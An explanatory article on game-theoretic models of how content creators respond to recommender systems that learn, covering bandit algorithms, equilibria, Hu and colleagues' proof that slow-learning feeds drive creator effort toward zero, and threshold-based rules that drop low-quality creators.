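# Strategic content creators and recommender systems that learn

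## How a feed learns and what creators want from it

A recommender system, or feed, is software that chooses which few of a platform's many items each user sees. On YouTube, TikTok or a news site, these items come from creators, meaning anyone who publishes videos, posts, songs or articles there and gains when the platform shows them. The feed learns from users' reactions, so what a creator publishes this week affects how often the platform shows that creator's work next month, and creators who understand this can plan around it. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to work out what such creators will publish and whether users gain or lose from it.

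### One cycle of a feed

Each cycle starts when a user opens the app. The system collects candidate items, scores them, shows those with the highest scores, records what the user does with them, and adjusts its scoring to fit the new record. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that the score predicts how likely the user is to click, like, buy or watch the item, given context such as the time of day and the device. Most platforms infer taste from purchases, searches and time spent rather than depending on explicit ratings.

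The social network X released the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The feed's design follows this pattern. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

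To score items quickly, a typical system represents each user and each item by a list of numbers called an embedding. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, called the inner product, is the score. For example, a user might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for interest in cooking and the second for interest in travel. A recipe video at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.78. A travel diary at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.70, so this user sees the recipe. For a second user at (0.6, 0.8), the recipe scores 0.62 and the diary 0.84, so that user sees the diary. Classic systems of this type use between 20 and 100 numbers per embedding. They learn the numbers from past behaviour, and nobody labels them "cooking" or "travel". In the current standard design, one neural network produces the user's embedding and another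 produces the item's.

Some game-theoretic models treat the direction of an item's embedding as its topic or style and the length as its quality. If the recipe video's embedding changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.8, 0.2), its score doubles for every user, and the creator has presumably worked harder to make it.

### Learning from what the feed shows

Users can react only to what they see. A video without clicks may be dull, or it may never have reached anyone. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses a news site as an example. Each time a reader arrives, the site picks one headline (an "arm") and learns only whether the reader clicks on that headline. If the site always runs the first headline, it will never find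 out whether the second is better, so it sometimes has to explore by showing items that do not currently look best. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) notes that exploration can lose clicks in the short term but gain more in the long term.

Two learning rules, Hedge and EXP3, recur throughout the research on creators. Both keep a running total for each arm and choose an arm at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × total), where η is the learning rate. Suppose two creators have running totals of 10 and 8 for a given user. The rule shows the leading creator 55% of the time if η = 0.1, and 88% if η = 1. With a low learning rate, a good or bad item changes a creator's future chances only slightly. Designers often add an exploration parameter, which reserves a share of rounds for picking an arm uniformly at random. If that share is 10%,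 the 88% falls to 84%. Hedge requires the system to observe how every arm would have done. EXP3 uses only the result of the arm it picked, and estimates the missing results by giving more weight to reactions to arms that it rarely picks.

Researchers evaluate such rules by regret, the total value a rule loses compared with a benchmark, usually the single arm that would have produced the most over the whole period. If the best headline would have drawn 100 clicks and the mix the site showed drew 85, regret is 15. For the best rules, regret over T rounds grows roughly with the square root of T, so 100 times as many rounds leads to about 10 times the regret, and the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. This holds even when an adversary sets the rewards in advance to make learning as hard as possible.

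### Exposure, engagement and user welfare

Suppose two creators each upload a video about fixing a dripping tap, and the feed shows each video to 1,000 people. The first creator names the faulty part in the first minute and shows how to repair it. A typical viewer watches for two minutes, closes the app and fixes the tap. The second creator withholds the answer until the end of a fifteen-minute video. A typical viewer stays for nine minutes, and dozens leave irritated comments.

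The two videos have equal exposure, which is how often the feed shows a creator's items. The second has much higher engagement, the reactions that the platform records, with more watch time and more comments. The first is better for user welfare, the value people get from what they see, but the platform doesn't record whether viewers fixed their taps. A creator who earns a fixed sum per showing has no immediate reason to prefer either video. But if the feed ranks by predicted watch time, it will show the second video more often next week, so even a creator who cares only about exposure has a reason to pad their videos.

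Creators want different things, and models differ in what they assume creators want. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, assume that creators maximise exposure, citing YouTube, where income is proportional to views. They concede that most creators there earn little, but a few popular, high-earning ones draw most of the traffic. Other motives can lead to the same behaviour, since a contributor who thinks the work will help people also wants the largest possible audience.

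### The game

The models share a basic sequence. The platform commits to a rule for choosing what to show. Creators, who know the rule, decide what to publish. Users then arrive and react, and each creator receives exposure or engagement minus the cost of production. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, applies this sequence to a feed that learns. One user arrives in each round. The platform picks one creator to show before it knows anything about that creator's new item, because it relies on user feedback to learn about new items. The creator earns 1 if the platform shows the item and 0 if not, and pays for production either way, since a video costs the same to make whether ten people watch it or a million. The cost is the length of the item's embedding raised to a fixed power; with a power of 2, doubling the quality quadruples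 the cost.

Creators in this model value future rewards but discount them. At a discount factor of 0.9, being shown ten rounds from now is worth about a third as much as being shown today. Because the platform chooses before it can judge the new item, today's effort can benefit a creator only in later rounds. Hu and colleagues also set the platform's reward in each round equal to the user's true value for the item, which is the inner product of the user and item embeddings. Engagement and user welfare therefore coincide, so any low quality in the model does not come from a misleading measure of engagement.

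Researchers predict what creators will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator can gain by changing only their own. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) studies a small case from web search. Two publishers each write about one topic, and the search engine puts a relevant page first, deciding by coin toss if both are relevant. Suppose two-thirds of queries concern topic A and one-third topic B. Each cell below gives publisher 1's share of all queries, then publisher 2's.

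| | Publisher 2 writes on A | Publisher 2 writes on B |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher 1 writes on A | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Publisher 1 writes on B | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

If both publishers write on A, each gets a third of the queries, and neither would get more by moving to B. This is an equilibrium, but it leaves every query about B unanswered. One publisher on each topic is also an equilibrium, and in that one every query is answered. So a game can have several equilibria of very different value to users, and proving that a bad one exists doesn't show that creators will end up in it. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible outcome to the worst equilibrium. Here it is 1.5, and Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no ranking function can lower it for this mix of queries.

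An equilibrium is pure if each creator makes one fixed choice and mixed if some choose at random. A mixed strategy can describe a creator who divides time among several kinds of item. Every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, but it may have no pure one, in which case creators may keep changing their choices indefinitely.

The platform moves first by committing to a policy, and creators then choose their best replies. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the platform as leader and the creators as followers. A sensible leader judges each policy by the equilibrium that follows from it. Hu and colleagues extend the textbook version with followers who compete with one another and plan over many rounds, and a leader that is still learning.

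### Why good learning from fixed items is not enough

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives a small example of what a platform can lose by ignoring how creators respond to it. The example has three users and two creators. Creator 1 can publish either of two items, and creator 2 has only one. The entries are users' satisfaction.

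| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator 1, option A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Creator 1, option B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Creator 2, only item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

For any fixed set of published items, a feed maximizes total satisfaction by showing each user the item that user likes best. With option B, creator 1 wins only user 3, and total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. If creator 1 earns per showing, they pick option A instead because it wins both users 2 and 3, even though user 3 barely likes the item and total satisfaction is only 2.0.

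A cruder rule, applied to the same numbers, shows each item with probability proportional to the user's satisfaction. Creator 1 can then expect about 1.30 showings from option A and about 1.84 from option B, so the creator switches to B, and total satisfaction comes to about 2.43. The cruder rule matches users less well to any given set of items, but it leaves them better off because it changes what the creator makes. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that neither rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every such game, so proportional display is not a general solution.

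Search engines face the same problem. They traditionally rank pages by the probability that each is relevant, which is optimal for a fixed collection under standard assumptions. Ben Basat and colleagues find that this remains optimal when two equally skilled publishers write single-topic pages. It can stop being optimal when publishers write better on some topics than on others, or can cover two topics on one page, and in some of these cases adding randomness to the ranking serves users better. The paper describes a publisher who deletes the unique, useful parts of a page to rank higher for more popular queries, so users lose that material even though the engine ranks the new page correctly.

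Low regret gives less protection here than it seems to, because it is calculated as if different choices would have left the payouts unchanged. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an example in which picking a certain arm first makes every arm carry the maximum loss in every later round. No arm would have done better in those later rounds, so regret is zero. Yet a learner who had started with a different arm and stayed with it would have lost nothing. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's result with what would have happened under another course of action, including the opponent's reactions. No bandit algorithm can keep policy regret low against an opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, a learner can keep it low by holding each choice for a block of rounds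 before updating.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, replace this artificial opponent with self-interested arms. Each arm receives a private reward when the learner picks it and decides how much to pass on. In their example, the learner runs EXP3, and one arm receives 1 each time it is picked while the other receives 0.8. If the better arm passes on slightly more than 0.8, EXP3 picks it nearly every round and it keeps about 0.2 per round. If both pass on nothing, EXP3 picks them about equally often and they keep roughly 0.5 and 0.4 per round, so both prefer this arrangement. The learner then earns almost nothing but still has low regret, because it would have earned little more by always picking either arm. Braverman and colleagues prove that for every rule with low regret against an adversary, some instances allow this kind of arrangement,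 though they leave open whether better equilibria also exist.

*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Feng and colleagues that standard bandit algorithms withstand manipulation when arms care only about how often the learner picks them. Creators also care about production costs, so they fall outside that case. A creator can gain by saving an hour of work even if the creator loses a few showings, much as an arm gains from the reward it keeps.

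### Origins

The first of these models dealt with sites that run on voluntary contributions, such as review pages and question-and-answer forums. In Ghosh and McAfee's 2011 model, which Ghosh recounts in *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, contributors decide both whether to post and how good to make the post. If exposure doesn't depend on quality, they flood the site with poor material. Ghosh and Hummel extended the question to bandits in 2013. Ben Basat and colleagues first published their analysis of search ranking in 2015, and Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz applied the approach to recommender systems in 2018, with creators choosing from a finite list of items. Hron and colleagues then let creators place an item anywhere in the embedding space, in what they call exposure games. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) extends this work to publishers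 whose content feeds AI question-answering systems. Most of the early recommender models treat the feed's rule as fixed. Hu and colleagues let it learn while creators publish, and prove that under Hedge and EXP3 with the usual learning rates, creators' effort falls toward zero.

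## Why slow learning leads creators to cut effort

When a feed learns slowly, the later exposure that rewards a good item arrives in small amounts, so a creator who discounts the future will put little effort into making one. Hu and colleagues proved this in a paper they posted in 2023 and published in 2026 at FORC, a symposium on responsible computing. Their theorem applies to every Nash equilibrium, so creators cannot settle on a better one, whereas in the two-publisher search game they could end up in a good equilibrium or a bad one.

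### The feed's rule

The model has P creators and T rounds, and every creator publishes a new item in every round. A creator's effort in round t, written e_t, is the length of that item's embedding. User embeddings all have length 1, so a user's value for an item is at most e_t, and it equals e_t only if the item's embedding points in the same direction as the user's.

As before, being shown earns the creator 1. The item costs e_t to the power c, and β is the discount factor.

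The first of the two learning rules, LinHedge, adapts Hedge to a feed whose users differ. When a user arrives, the rule takes everything creator j has published so far, computes the inner product of each item with this user's embedding, and adds up the results to get a total S_j. A creator with fifty good recipe videos has a high total for a keen cook and a low one for someone who only watches travel diaries. The feed then draws one creator at random, with these chances:

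chance of showing creator j = (1 − γ) × exp(η_t × S_j) / [sum of exp(η_t × S_k) over all creators k] + γ/P

Here η_t is the learning rate in round t, which may fall over time but never rises, and γ is the share of forced exploration.

Like Hedge, LinHedge needs information about every item, including those the feed showed to nobody. LinEXP3, the second rule, uses the same formula but replaces each past embedding with an estimate that is correct on average. Suppose there is only one topic, the feed shows a creator's item with probability 0.2, and the item is worth 0.5 to users. The estimate is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if the feed shows the item and 0 if it does not, which averages to 0.5.

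Each creator fixes a complete plan of items before the first round. They cannot adapt during play, an assumption that later work relaxes.

### The value of a single item

The proof compares a creator's equilibrium plan with the same plan altered so that the creator publishes a zero-effort item in some round s. The original plan must be at least as good for the creator, or the creator would switch. So the exposure from the round-s item must be worth at least the item's cost, e_s^c.

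The item brings in nothing in round s itself, since the feed has already chosen whom to show. In a later round t, the item adds at most e_s to the creator's total S_j, and so at most η_t × e_s to the exponent in the formula. The chance of being shown never changes by more than the exponent does. Removing the item therefore lowers the creator's chance in round t by at most

(1 − γ) × η_t × e_s

This is a special case of Hu and colleagues' Lemma 3. In the general form for LinHedge, a creator's exposure in round t differs between any two plans by at most (1 − γ) × η_t times the sum of the distances between the two plans' items up to that round.

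It remains to add up the later rounds. Seen from round s, exposure one round later counts β, two rounds later β², and so on to the end of the game, and these weights add up to β(1 − β^(T−s))/(1 − β). Since the learning rate never rises, η_(s+1) can stand in for all the later rates. The condition that the item must pay for itself then becomes

e_s^c ≤ (1 − γ) × η_(s+1) × e_s × β(1 − β^(T−s))/(1 − β)

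Both sides contain e_s. Dividing by it and taking a root gives Theorem 1, which holds for any number of creators and any mix of user tastes:

e_s ≤ [ η_(s+1) × (1 − γ) × β(1 − β^(T−s))/(1 − β) ]^(1/(c−1))

The formula applies when c is above 1. When c equals 1, effort is zero if the quantity in square brackets is below 1, and the theorem sets no limit on effort if that quantity is above 1. The same bound applies to user welfare, because no user can get more value from an item than the effort put into it.

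### How fast the bound falls

With c = 2, a discount factor of 0.9, no forced exploration and a very long horizon, the discounting term is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the bound on effort is nine times the learning rate. A standard learning rate is 1/√t. The table shows the resulting bound, along with the bounds for a less patient and a more patient creator.

| Round | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
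| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.099 |

In round 10,000, for example, the learning rate is 0.01. An item of effort 0.5 has a cost of 0.25 and raises the creator's chance of being shown by at most 0.005 in each later round. For a creator with β = 0.9, that increase is worth at most 9 × 0.005 = 0.045 in total. The gain can cover the cost only if the effort is 0.09 or less.

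The bound falls as creators become less patient, because all of the reward for effort lies in the future. (Hu and colleagues write that the bound decreases in the discount factor β, but their formula and explanation both show that it increases.) For any β below 1, the bound still goes to zero as the learning rate does, but when creators are more patient, the learning rate must be lower before the bound gets close to zero.

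The bound on effort also depends on the other quantities in the formula. In the last round, effort is zero because no future exposure remains. A higher cost power raises the bound because it lowers the cost of items of length below 1: in round 10,000 with β = 0.9, the bound is 0.09 at c = 2 and 0.3 at c = 3. Forced exploration lowers the bound because creators receive the exploration share of exposure whatever they publish. Some platforms might prefer a constant learning rate, usually about 1/√T. If T is a million, this rate holds effort at or below 0.009 from the first round, whereas the declining rate allows up to 0.9 in round 100.

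Actual effort under LinHedge should be well below these limits because the proof is loose in two places. First, it allows the chance of being shown to rise one for one with the exponent, but the true rate is at most a quarter, and it is 0.09 among ten creators with equal records. Second, it requires only that an item break even overall, whereas a creator who maximises profit stops earlier, when the marginal benefit of effort equals its marginal cost. With c = 2, correcting for both divides the bound by eight, to about 0.011 in round 10,000.

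How much this matters in practice depends on how long a round lasts. For a creator who uploads weekly and values a reward six months away at half its present worth, the weekly discount factor is about 0.974, and the bound is still about 1.6 after ten years of uploads. An item of effort 1 already costs as much as one showing earns, so the theorem by itself rules out very little over that period. The theorem is more restrictive for creators who publish many times a day and for those who may soon quit, since a high chance of leaving has the same effect as impatience.

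Hu and colleagues use LinHedge and LinEXP3 to represent any system that learns without accounting for how its learning affects creators. They don't expect large platforms to run either rule as written. They also note that a real platform may have information about a new item before showing it to anyone. If the platform could judge quality at upload, it could reward effort immediately, and the first step of the argument would no longer hold.

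### When the feed sees only what it shows

The proof is harder under LinEXP3 because one changed item can affect the estimates for every creator. If a creator publishes a poor video in round s, the feed becomes slightly less likely to show that creator in round s + 1. It may then show somebody else and collect a different reaction, which alters its choice in round s + 2, and so on. Because comparing the two plans item by item no longer works, the second half of Lemma 3 bounds the difference in exposure by the learning rate times the combined effort of all creators in every round since the change.

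To use this, Hu and colleagues need a limit on every creator's effort, and they derive one that holds for any learning rule. In the worst case, a creator who puts no effort into an item loses all later exposure, which is worth at most β/(1 − β). No creator will put more into a single item than that exposure is worth, so effort can never exceed (β/(1 − β))^(1/c). With β = 0.9 and c = 2, this cap is 3. The cap also shows how much effort ordinary learning fails to elicit. Hu and colleagues' fix is to drop creators who fall below a standard, which raises effort by putting far more of that future exposure at risk.

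Theorem 2 combines the two limits. For a long horizon it reads

e_s ≤ [ η_(s+1) × P × (1 − γ) × β^(1+1/c) / (1 − β)^(2+1/c) ]^(1/c)

For a finite horizon, the bracketed expression also contains the factor 1 − β^(T−s)(T − s + 1) + β^(T−s+1)(T − s), which approaches 1 as the remaining time grows.

This bound also goes to zero as the learning rate falls, but it is far weaker than the one in Theorem 1. With ten creators, β = 0.9, c = 2 and no forced exploration, the bracket equals 2,700 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1/√t, the bound in round 10,000 is about 5.2, which is above the general cap of 3, so it adds nothing. It drops below the cap only after about 90,000 rounds. In round 1,000,000 it is 1.6, compared with 0.009 under LinHedge. The theorem therefore proves that effort eventually vanishes under bandit feedback, but not that this happens within any period that matters to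 a platform.

The factor P comes from adding up all the creators' effort in the proof, so it isn't evidence that effort rises with the number of creators. Hu and colleagues suspect that a sharper analysis could remove the factor.

### Why platforms can't simply learn faster

Platforms have a reason to keep the learning rate η small, even though a small rate causes the problem. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard bound on Hedge's regret is ln(P)/η + ηT/8. A very low rate makes the first term large, because the feed takes too long to favour good creators, and a high rate makes the second term large, because the feed overreacts to recent results. With P = 10 creators and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the bound is smallest at a rate of about 0.004, where it is about 1,070. At a rate of 1.23, it is about 154,000.

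A platform might accept that loss in exchange for better content, but it would then be hard to predict what creators would do. If one of ten creators has a total S_j that is 1 higher than everyone else's, a learning rate of 0.01 gives that creator 10.1% of the exposure, hardly more than an equal share. A learning rate of 5 gives the same creator 94%. The game is then close to a winner-take-all contest, and such contests often have no stable outcome in which all competitors do the same thing.

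Hu and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one topic, a cost power of 1, more than two creators and a fixed learning rate. They look for an equilibrium in which all creators follow the same plan without randomising. With ten creators, β = 0.9 and a long horizon, each extra unit of effort in the first round costs 1 and brings in later exposure worth 0.81 × η, as long as everyone's record is equal. There are two possibilities:

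- If η is below about 1.23, extra effort does not pay at any common level above zero. Each creator would like to cut back, so the only possible equilibrium of this kind is zero effort by everyone.
- If η is above 1.23, every creator would like to do slightly more than the others in the first round, whatever the others are doing. Yet no creator will pay more than the general cap, so the race has no level at which all of them could stop.

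At the threshold, a creator who pulls ahead gets increasing returns, which again rules out a common plan. Therefore, no fixed learning rate produces an equilibrium in which all creators choose the same positive effort.

This result does not prove that fast learning leads to poor content. Equilibria in which creators randomise still exist, and there may also be equilibria in which some creators work hard and others do little. Either kind might serve users better than slow learning does, a question Hu and colleagues leave open.

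### Why delayed feedback doesn't help

A learning system can benefit from reacting slowly when people try to mislead it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader who learns about one long-lived follower from the follower's choices. One application is a seller who does not know what buyers will pay. Suppose a repeat buyer values a good at 0.6 and the seller offers it at 0.5. The buyer gains 0.1 by accepting, but might refuse in the hope that the seller will conclude the price is too high.

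The seller can remedy this by waiting D rounds before using each response, so that a refusal today cannot affect prices until then. When payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, everything the buyer could gain from that point on is worth at most β^D/(1 − β) today. With β = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 the buyer would give up by refusing. So the buyer accepts, and the seller gets a truthful response.

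Delay increases the learner's regret. The simplest way to build it in is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, which can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this increase in several settings by collecting responses in batches and updating only after each batch. Their algorithms must also tolerate small errors, because a follower may still deviate when the loss from doing so is tiny.

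With creators, the same delay makes matters worse. A buyer who considers only today's payoff accepts any price below the good's value, so delay encourages honest responses. But a creator who considers only today's payoff publishes something that takes no effort, because the feed has already chosen whom to show. Under any learning rule with a delay of D rounds, the highest production cost a creator would accept for an item falls from β/(1 − β) to β^D/(1 − β), which is also the limit on the buyer's gain from a false refusal. At β = 0.9 and D = 50, it falls from 9 to about 0.05. With c = 2, the cap on effort drops from 3 to 0.23. Hu and colleagues say that the earlier work aims to discourage gaming, while theirs aims to encourage investment. A platform that faces both problems has to compromise, because a delay long enough to make manipulation pointless also removes most of the reward for good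 work.

### When creators choose quality once

Earlier bandit models of user-generated content gave more hopeful results about effort. In *Learning and incentives in user-generated content* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2013), each potential contributor decides once whether to post and how good the post will be. Quality is the probability that a viewer votes for the post, and it is the same for all T viewers. Each contributor maximizes views minus the cost of quality. *Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Ghosh, 2013) describes this model and its results.

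The platform runs UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", a standard bandit algorithm. It shows every post once, and after that it always shows the post with the highest value of

share of positive votes so far + √(2 ln T / number of times shown)

The second term is a bonus for posts the platform knows little about. With a million viewers, the bonus is about 1.7 after ten showings and 0.17 after a thousand.

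The outcome then depends on the number of viewers per contributor. If the audience grows sufficiently faster than the number of contributors, everyone participates, and the probability that a contributor chooses anything below the highest possible quality goes to zero. The platform's regret per viewer also goes to zero. Ghosh measures this regret against the best post anyone could have made, which is a much stricter benchmark than the best post actually made.

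If the number of contributors grows in proportion to the audience, however, the bonus outweighs the votes and UCB shows all posts about equally often. A better post then gains at most about one extra view, so no contributor puts in more than one view's worth of effort beyond what the lowest-effort post requires. The proposed fix is to choose about √T posts at random, or a thousand posts for a million viewers, and run UCB only on those. Most contributors on a crowded site would get no views, but the selected ones would compete for an audience large enough to reward quality, which restores near-maximal quality in equilibrium.

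Fixed quality explains part of the contrast with Hu and colleagues. Someone who writes an excellent answer once can collect views from it for years, whereas a creator in the newer model has to put in effort again for each item. The earlier model also leaves out discounting. Total views can grow without limit as the audience grows, while the effort a good post takes stays the same, so quality becomes worthwhile on a large enough site. With discounting, the total value of future exposure is limited, however many rounds follow. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having to renew content, because they also differ in how much creators value future views.

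*Incentivizing High Quality User Contributions* (Liu and Ho, 2018) models contributors who arrive one at a time, each with an item whose quality is fixed and drawn at random. Each contributor sees what is on the site and decides only whether to post. Posting takes effort, and the reward is the number of times the platform shows the item.

In this setting, the danger is too much content. A standard bandit algorithm has to show a weak item a number of times proportional to log T to identify it with confidence. For a site with T = 1,000,000 rounds, the usual guarantee for UCB allows about 440 showings of an item that 40% of viewers like when 90% like the best item. Once T is large enough, this exposure is worth more than the effort of posting, so creators post whatever they have. With so many items, the platform never stops exploring, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Liu and Ho call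 this the curse of exploration. Like the (1 − γ) factor in Theorem 1, it arises because creators receive exposure regardless of quality.

Their algorithm, Rand_UCB, admits a new item in round t with probability M/t, where M is a constant, and otherwise discards it. With M = 10, it admits every item in the first ten rounds but only 1% by round 1,000. Late contributors with weak items can no longer expect enough views to justify the effort, so they stop posting after a number of rounds proportional to log T. Posting is still worthwhile for contributors whose items can stay near the top, because an admitted item can get views for the rest of the game. Liu and Ho prove that the best item on the site approaches the highest possible quality as T grows.

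They also ran simulations with 10,000 rounds and one displayed item per round. When everyone posted regardless of incentives, the declining admission probability gave users a better experience than any of four fixed probabilities between 0.001 and 1. When contributors responded strategically, Rand_UCB did much better than ordinary UCB.

A site could hardly tell new contributors that it will probably throw their work away unseen. Liu and Ho therefore suggest a milder version, which shows every item a small fixed number of times and then drops items at random or according to their feedback. As long as this guaranteed exposure is worth less than the effort of posting, weak contributors still have no reason to post.

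## Learning rules that drop creators who fall below a standard

When a feed learns slowly, one bad item barely reduces its creator's future exposure. Hu and colleagues propose that the platform respond to a bad item by ending that exposure entirely. They borrow the idea from content moderation, but their platform drops creators for low quality, whereas moderators usually act against offensive or dangerous posts. Of their three algorithms, PunishHedge covers a feed with a single topic, PunishLinDirectionHedge holds all creators to one standard across many topics, and PunishUserUtility sets a separate standard for each creator.

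### PunishHedge and the break-even threshold

PunishHedge keeps a list of active creators, which at the start includes everyone. Each round has three steps:

1. The feed picks one active creator with the Hedge formula and shows that creator's new item.
2. The platform inspects the new items of all active creators, including those it did not show.
3. It permanently removes anyone whose item has a quality below a threshold q. If nobody is left, the feed shows nothing from then on.

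The result depends on q. Suppose all P creators have met the threshold so far, so each has a 1/P chance of exposure per round. Meeting it again costs q^c now and preserves the 1/P chance in the next round, which is worth β/P today. The effort pays if

q^c < β/P, or equivalently q < (β/P)^(1/c)

Meeting the threshold also lets the creator continue after the next round. But every later round involves the same trade of effort now for exposure one round later, so the condition doesn't depend on the length of the game. Hu and colleagues set q slightly below the break-even value. They prove that in a long enough game, with a learning rate of about 1/√T, the only equilibrium is for all creators to publish at exactly q in every round except the last.

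With β = 0.9 and c = 2, the threshold is √0.09 = 0.30 for ten creators and √0.009 ≈ 0.095 for a hundred. Both are well above the limit of 0.009 in the earlier million-round LinHedge example.

No creator exceeds the threshold, because the feed still learns slowly. At q = 0.30, extra effort lowers a creator's payoff by 0.6 per unit, and the later exposure it brings adds at most nine times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1/√T, the gain is smaller than the loss once the game is longer than 225 rounds. The low learning rate caused the original problem, but here it helps by preventing the race between creators that makes fast learning unstable.

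As under LinHedge, effort is zero in the last round, when no later exposure is at stake. Creators still have a reason to exert effort in round T − 1, because it earns them exposure in round T even though everyone knows that the final item will be worthless. In many other repeated games, a breakdown in the last round spreads backwards until nobody cooperates.

If the platform sets the threshold too high, creators accept removal. Suppose it asks ten creators for q = 0.4. Meeting this threshold lowers a creator's utility by 0.16 per round and secures next-round exposure worth only 0.09. A creator therefore does better by publishing something worthless in round 1, which still has a chance of exposure, and then leaving. But if only five creators remain, the next round's exposure is worth 0.18 to each of them, which is enough to make staying worthwhile. So in one equilibrium, five creators meet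 the threshold and five leave after round 1, though the rule doesn't determine which creators stay. Above a threshold of about 0.95, even a creator with the whole audience would leave.

The right threshold also depends on each creator's discount factor β, which the platform can't observe directly. With ten creators and q just under 0.30, any creator with β = 0.8 would leave. To keep every creator, the platform has to set the threshold for the least patient one.

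### What a single direction costs

PunishLinDirectionHedge extends the rule to several topics. The platform chooses one direction in the embedding space, for example an equal mix of cooking and travel, and removes any creator whose item vector is shorter than q or points in another direction. The break-even threshold stays the same.

If the platform chooses the average direction of its users' tastes, users receive a value of q times the length of the average user embedding. That length is 1 when everyone has the same tastes and shrinks as tastes diverge. It is 0.71 for two equally large groups with no tastes in common, and 0.1 for a hundred such groups. With ten creators and two groups, a threshold of 0.30 gives users a value of 0.21.

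Users lose in two ways. First, ten creators make interchangeable items for the same audience, so each gets a tenth of the exposure that a sole creator would get and can justify only a tenth of the production cost. Second, cooks and travellers all receive the same item, which is half about cooking and half about travel.

### Individual standards and specialisation

PunishUserUtility addresses both losses. The platform gives each creator a standard in the form of an item embedding. When a user arrives, the platform picks the active creator whose standard would give that user the most value, regardless of the items creators have actually made, and breaks ties at random. After each round, it removes any creator whose item would give some type of user less value than the creator's standard would. The rule uses no learning rate or running totals. Creators keep their audience by meeting their standard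 and gain no users by exceeding it.

To set the standards, the platform solves an optimisation problem. It maximises the average value that users would get from the best standard for them, subject to this limit for every creator j:

(length of creator j's standard)^c ≤ β × (share of users the feed assigns to creator j)

This is PunishHedge's break-even condition with the creator's own audience share in place of 1/P. Hu and colleagues then scale the solution down slightly so that creators strictly prefer to stay. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists and that, in every equilibrium, users get at least the planned value in all rounds but the last.

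One simple plan assigns the whole audience to one creator and sets a standard of zero for every other creator. At β = 0.9 and c = 2, the favoured creator will find it worthwhile to exert effort up to 0.95, no matter how many others are on the platform.

Whether the platform should split the audience depends on how far tastes differ. Suppose there are two equally common types of user, whose embeddings are an angle θ apart. A single creator can afford effort β^(1/c), but an item halfway between the two tastes gives each user only cos(θ/2) of its full value. Two specialists match their users perfectly, but with half the audience each can afford only (β/2)^(1/c). The compromise is better when cos(θ/2) is above 2^(−1/c), which means

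θ < 2 arccos(2^(−1/c))

Beyond this angle, specialists serve users better. At c = 2 the critical angle is exactly 90°, the widest angle possible in this model because embeddings have no negative entries, so specialisation never beats the compromise. The critical angle falls to about 65° at c = 4 and 42° at c = 10. The two users from the recipe example, at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), are only 16° apart, and specialists would serve them better only if c were above about 69. Adding more creators doesn't change these results, because the best plan for two types of user needs work from at most two creators.

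The table shows users' average value with ten creators, β = 0.9, and two groups that have nothing in common. PunishUserUtility uses whichever of the two middle plans is better.

| Cost power c | PunishLinDirectionHedge | One creator serves both groups | Two specialists | Upper bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.73 |
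| 10 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.25 |

Specialists do better as c rises because even a creator with a small audience can then make an item of length close to 1 without a loss. In the limit, every creator can make an item of length 1 without a loss. If there are at least as many creators as types of user, each type then gets a perfectly matched item worth 1, and Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better.

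### How far the result is from the best possible

The upper bound in the last column is the general cap on effort, (β/(1 − β))^(1/c), which also limits what users can receive. At c = 2, this bound is about 4.5 times what PunishUserUtility achieves for the two groups. Hu and colleagues leave open how to close this gap.

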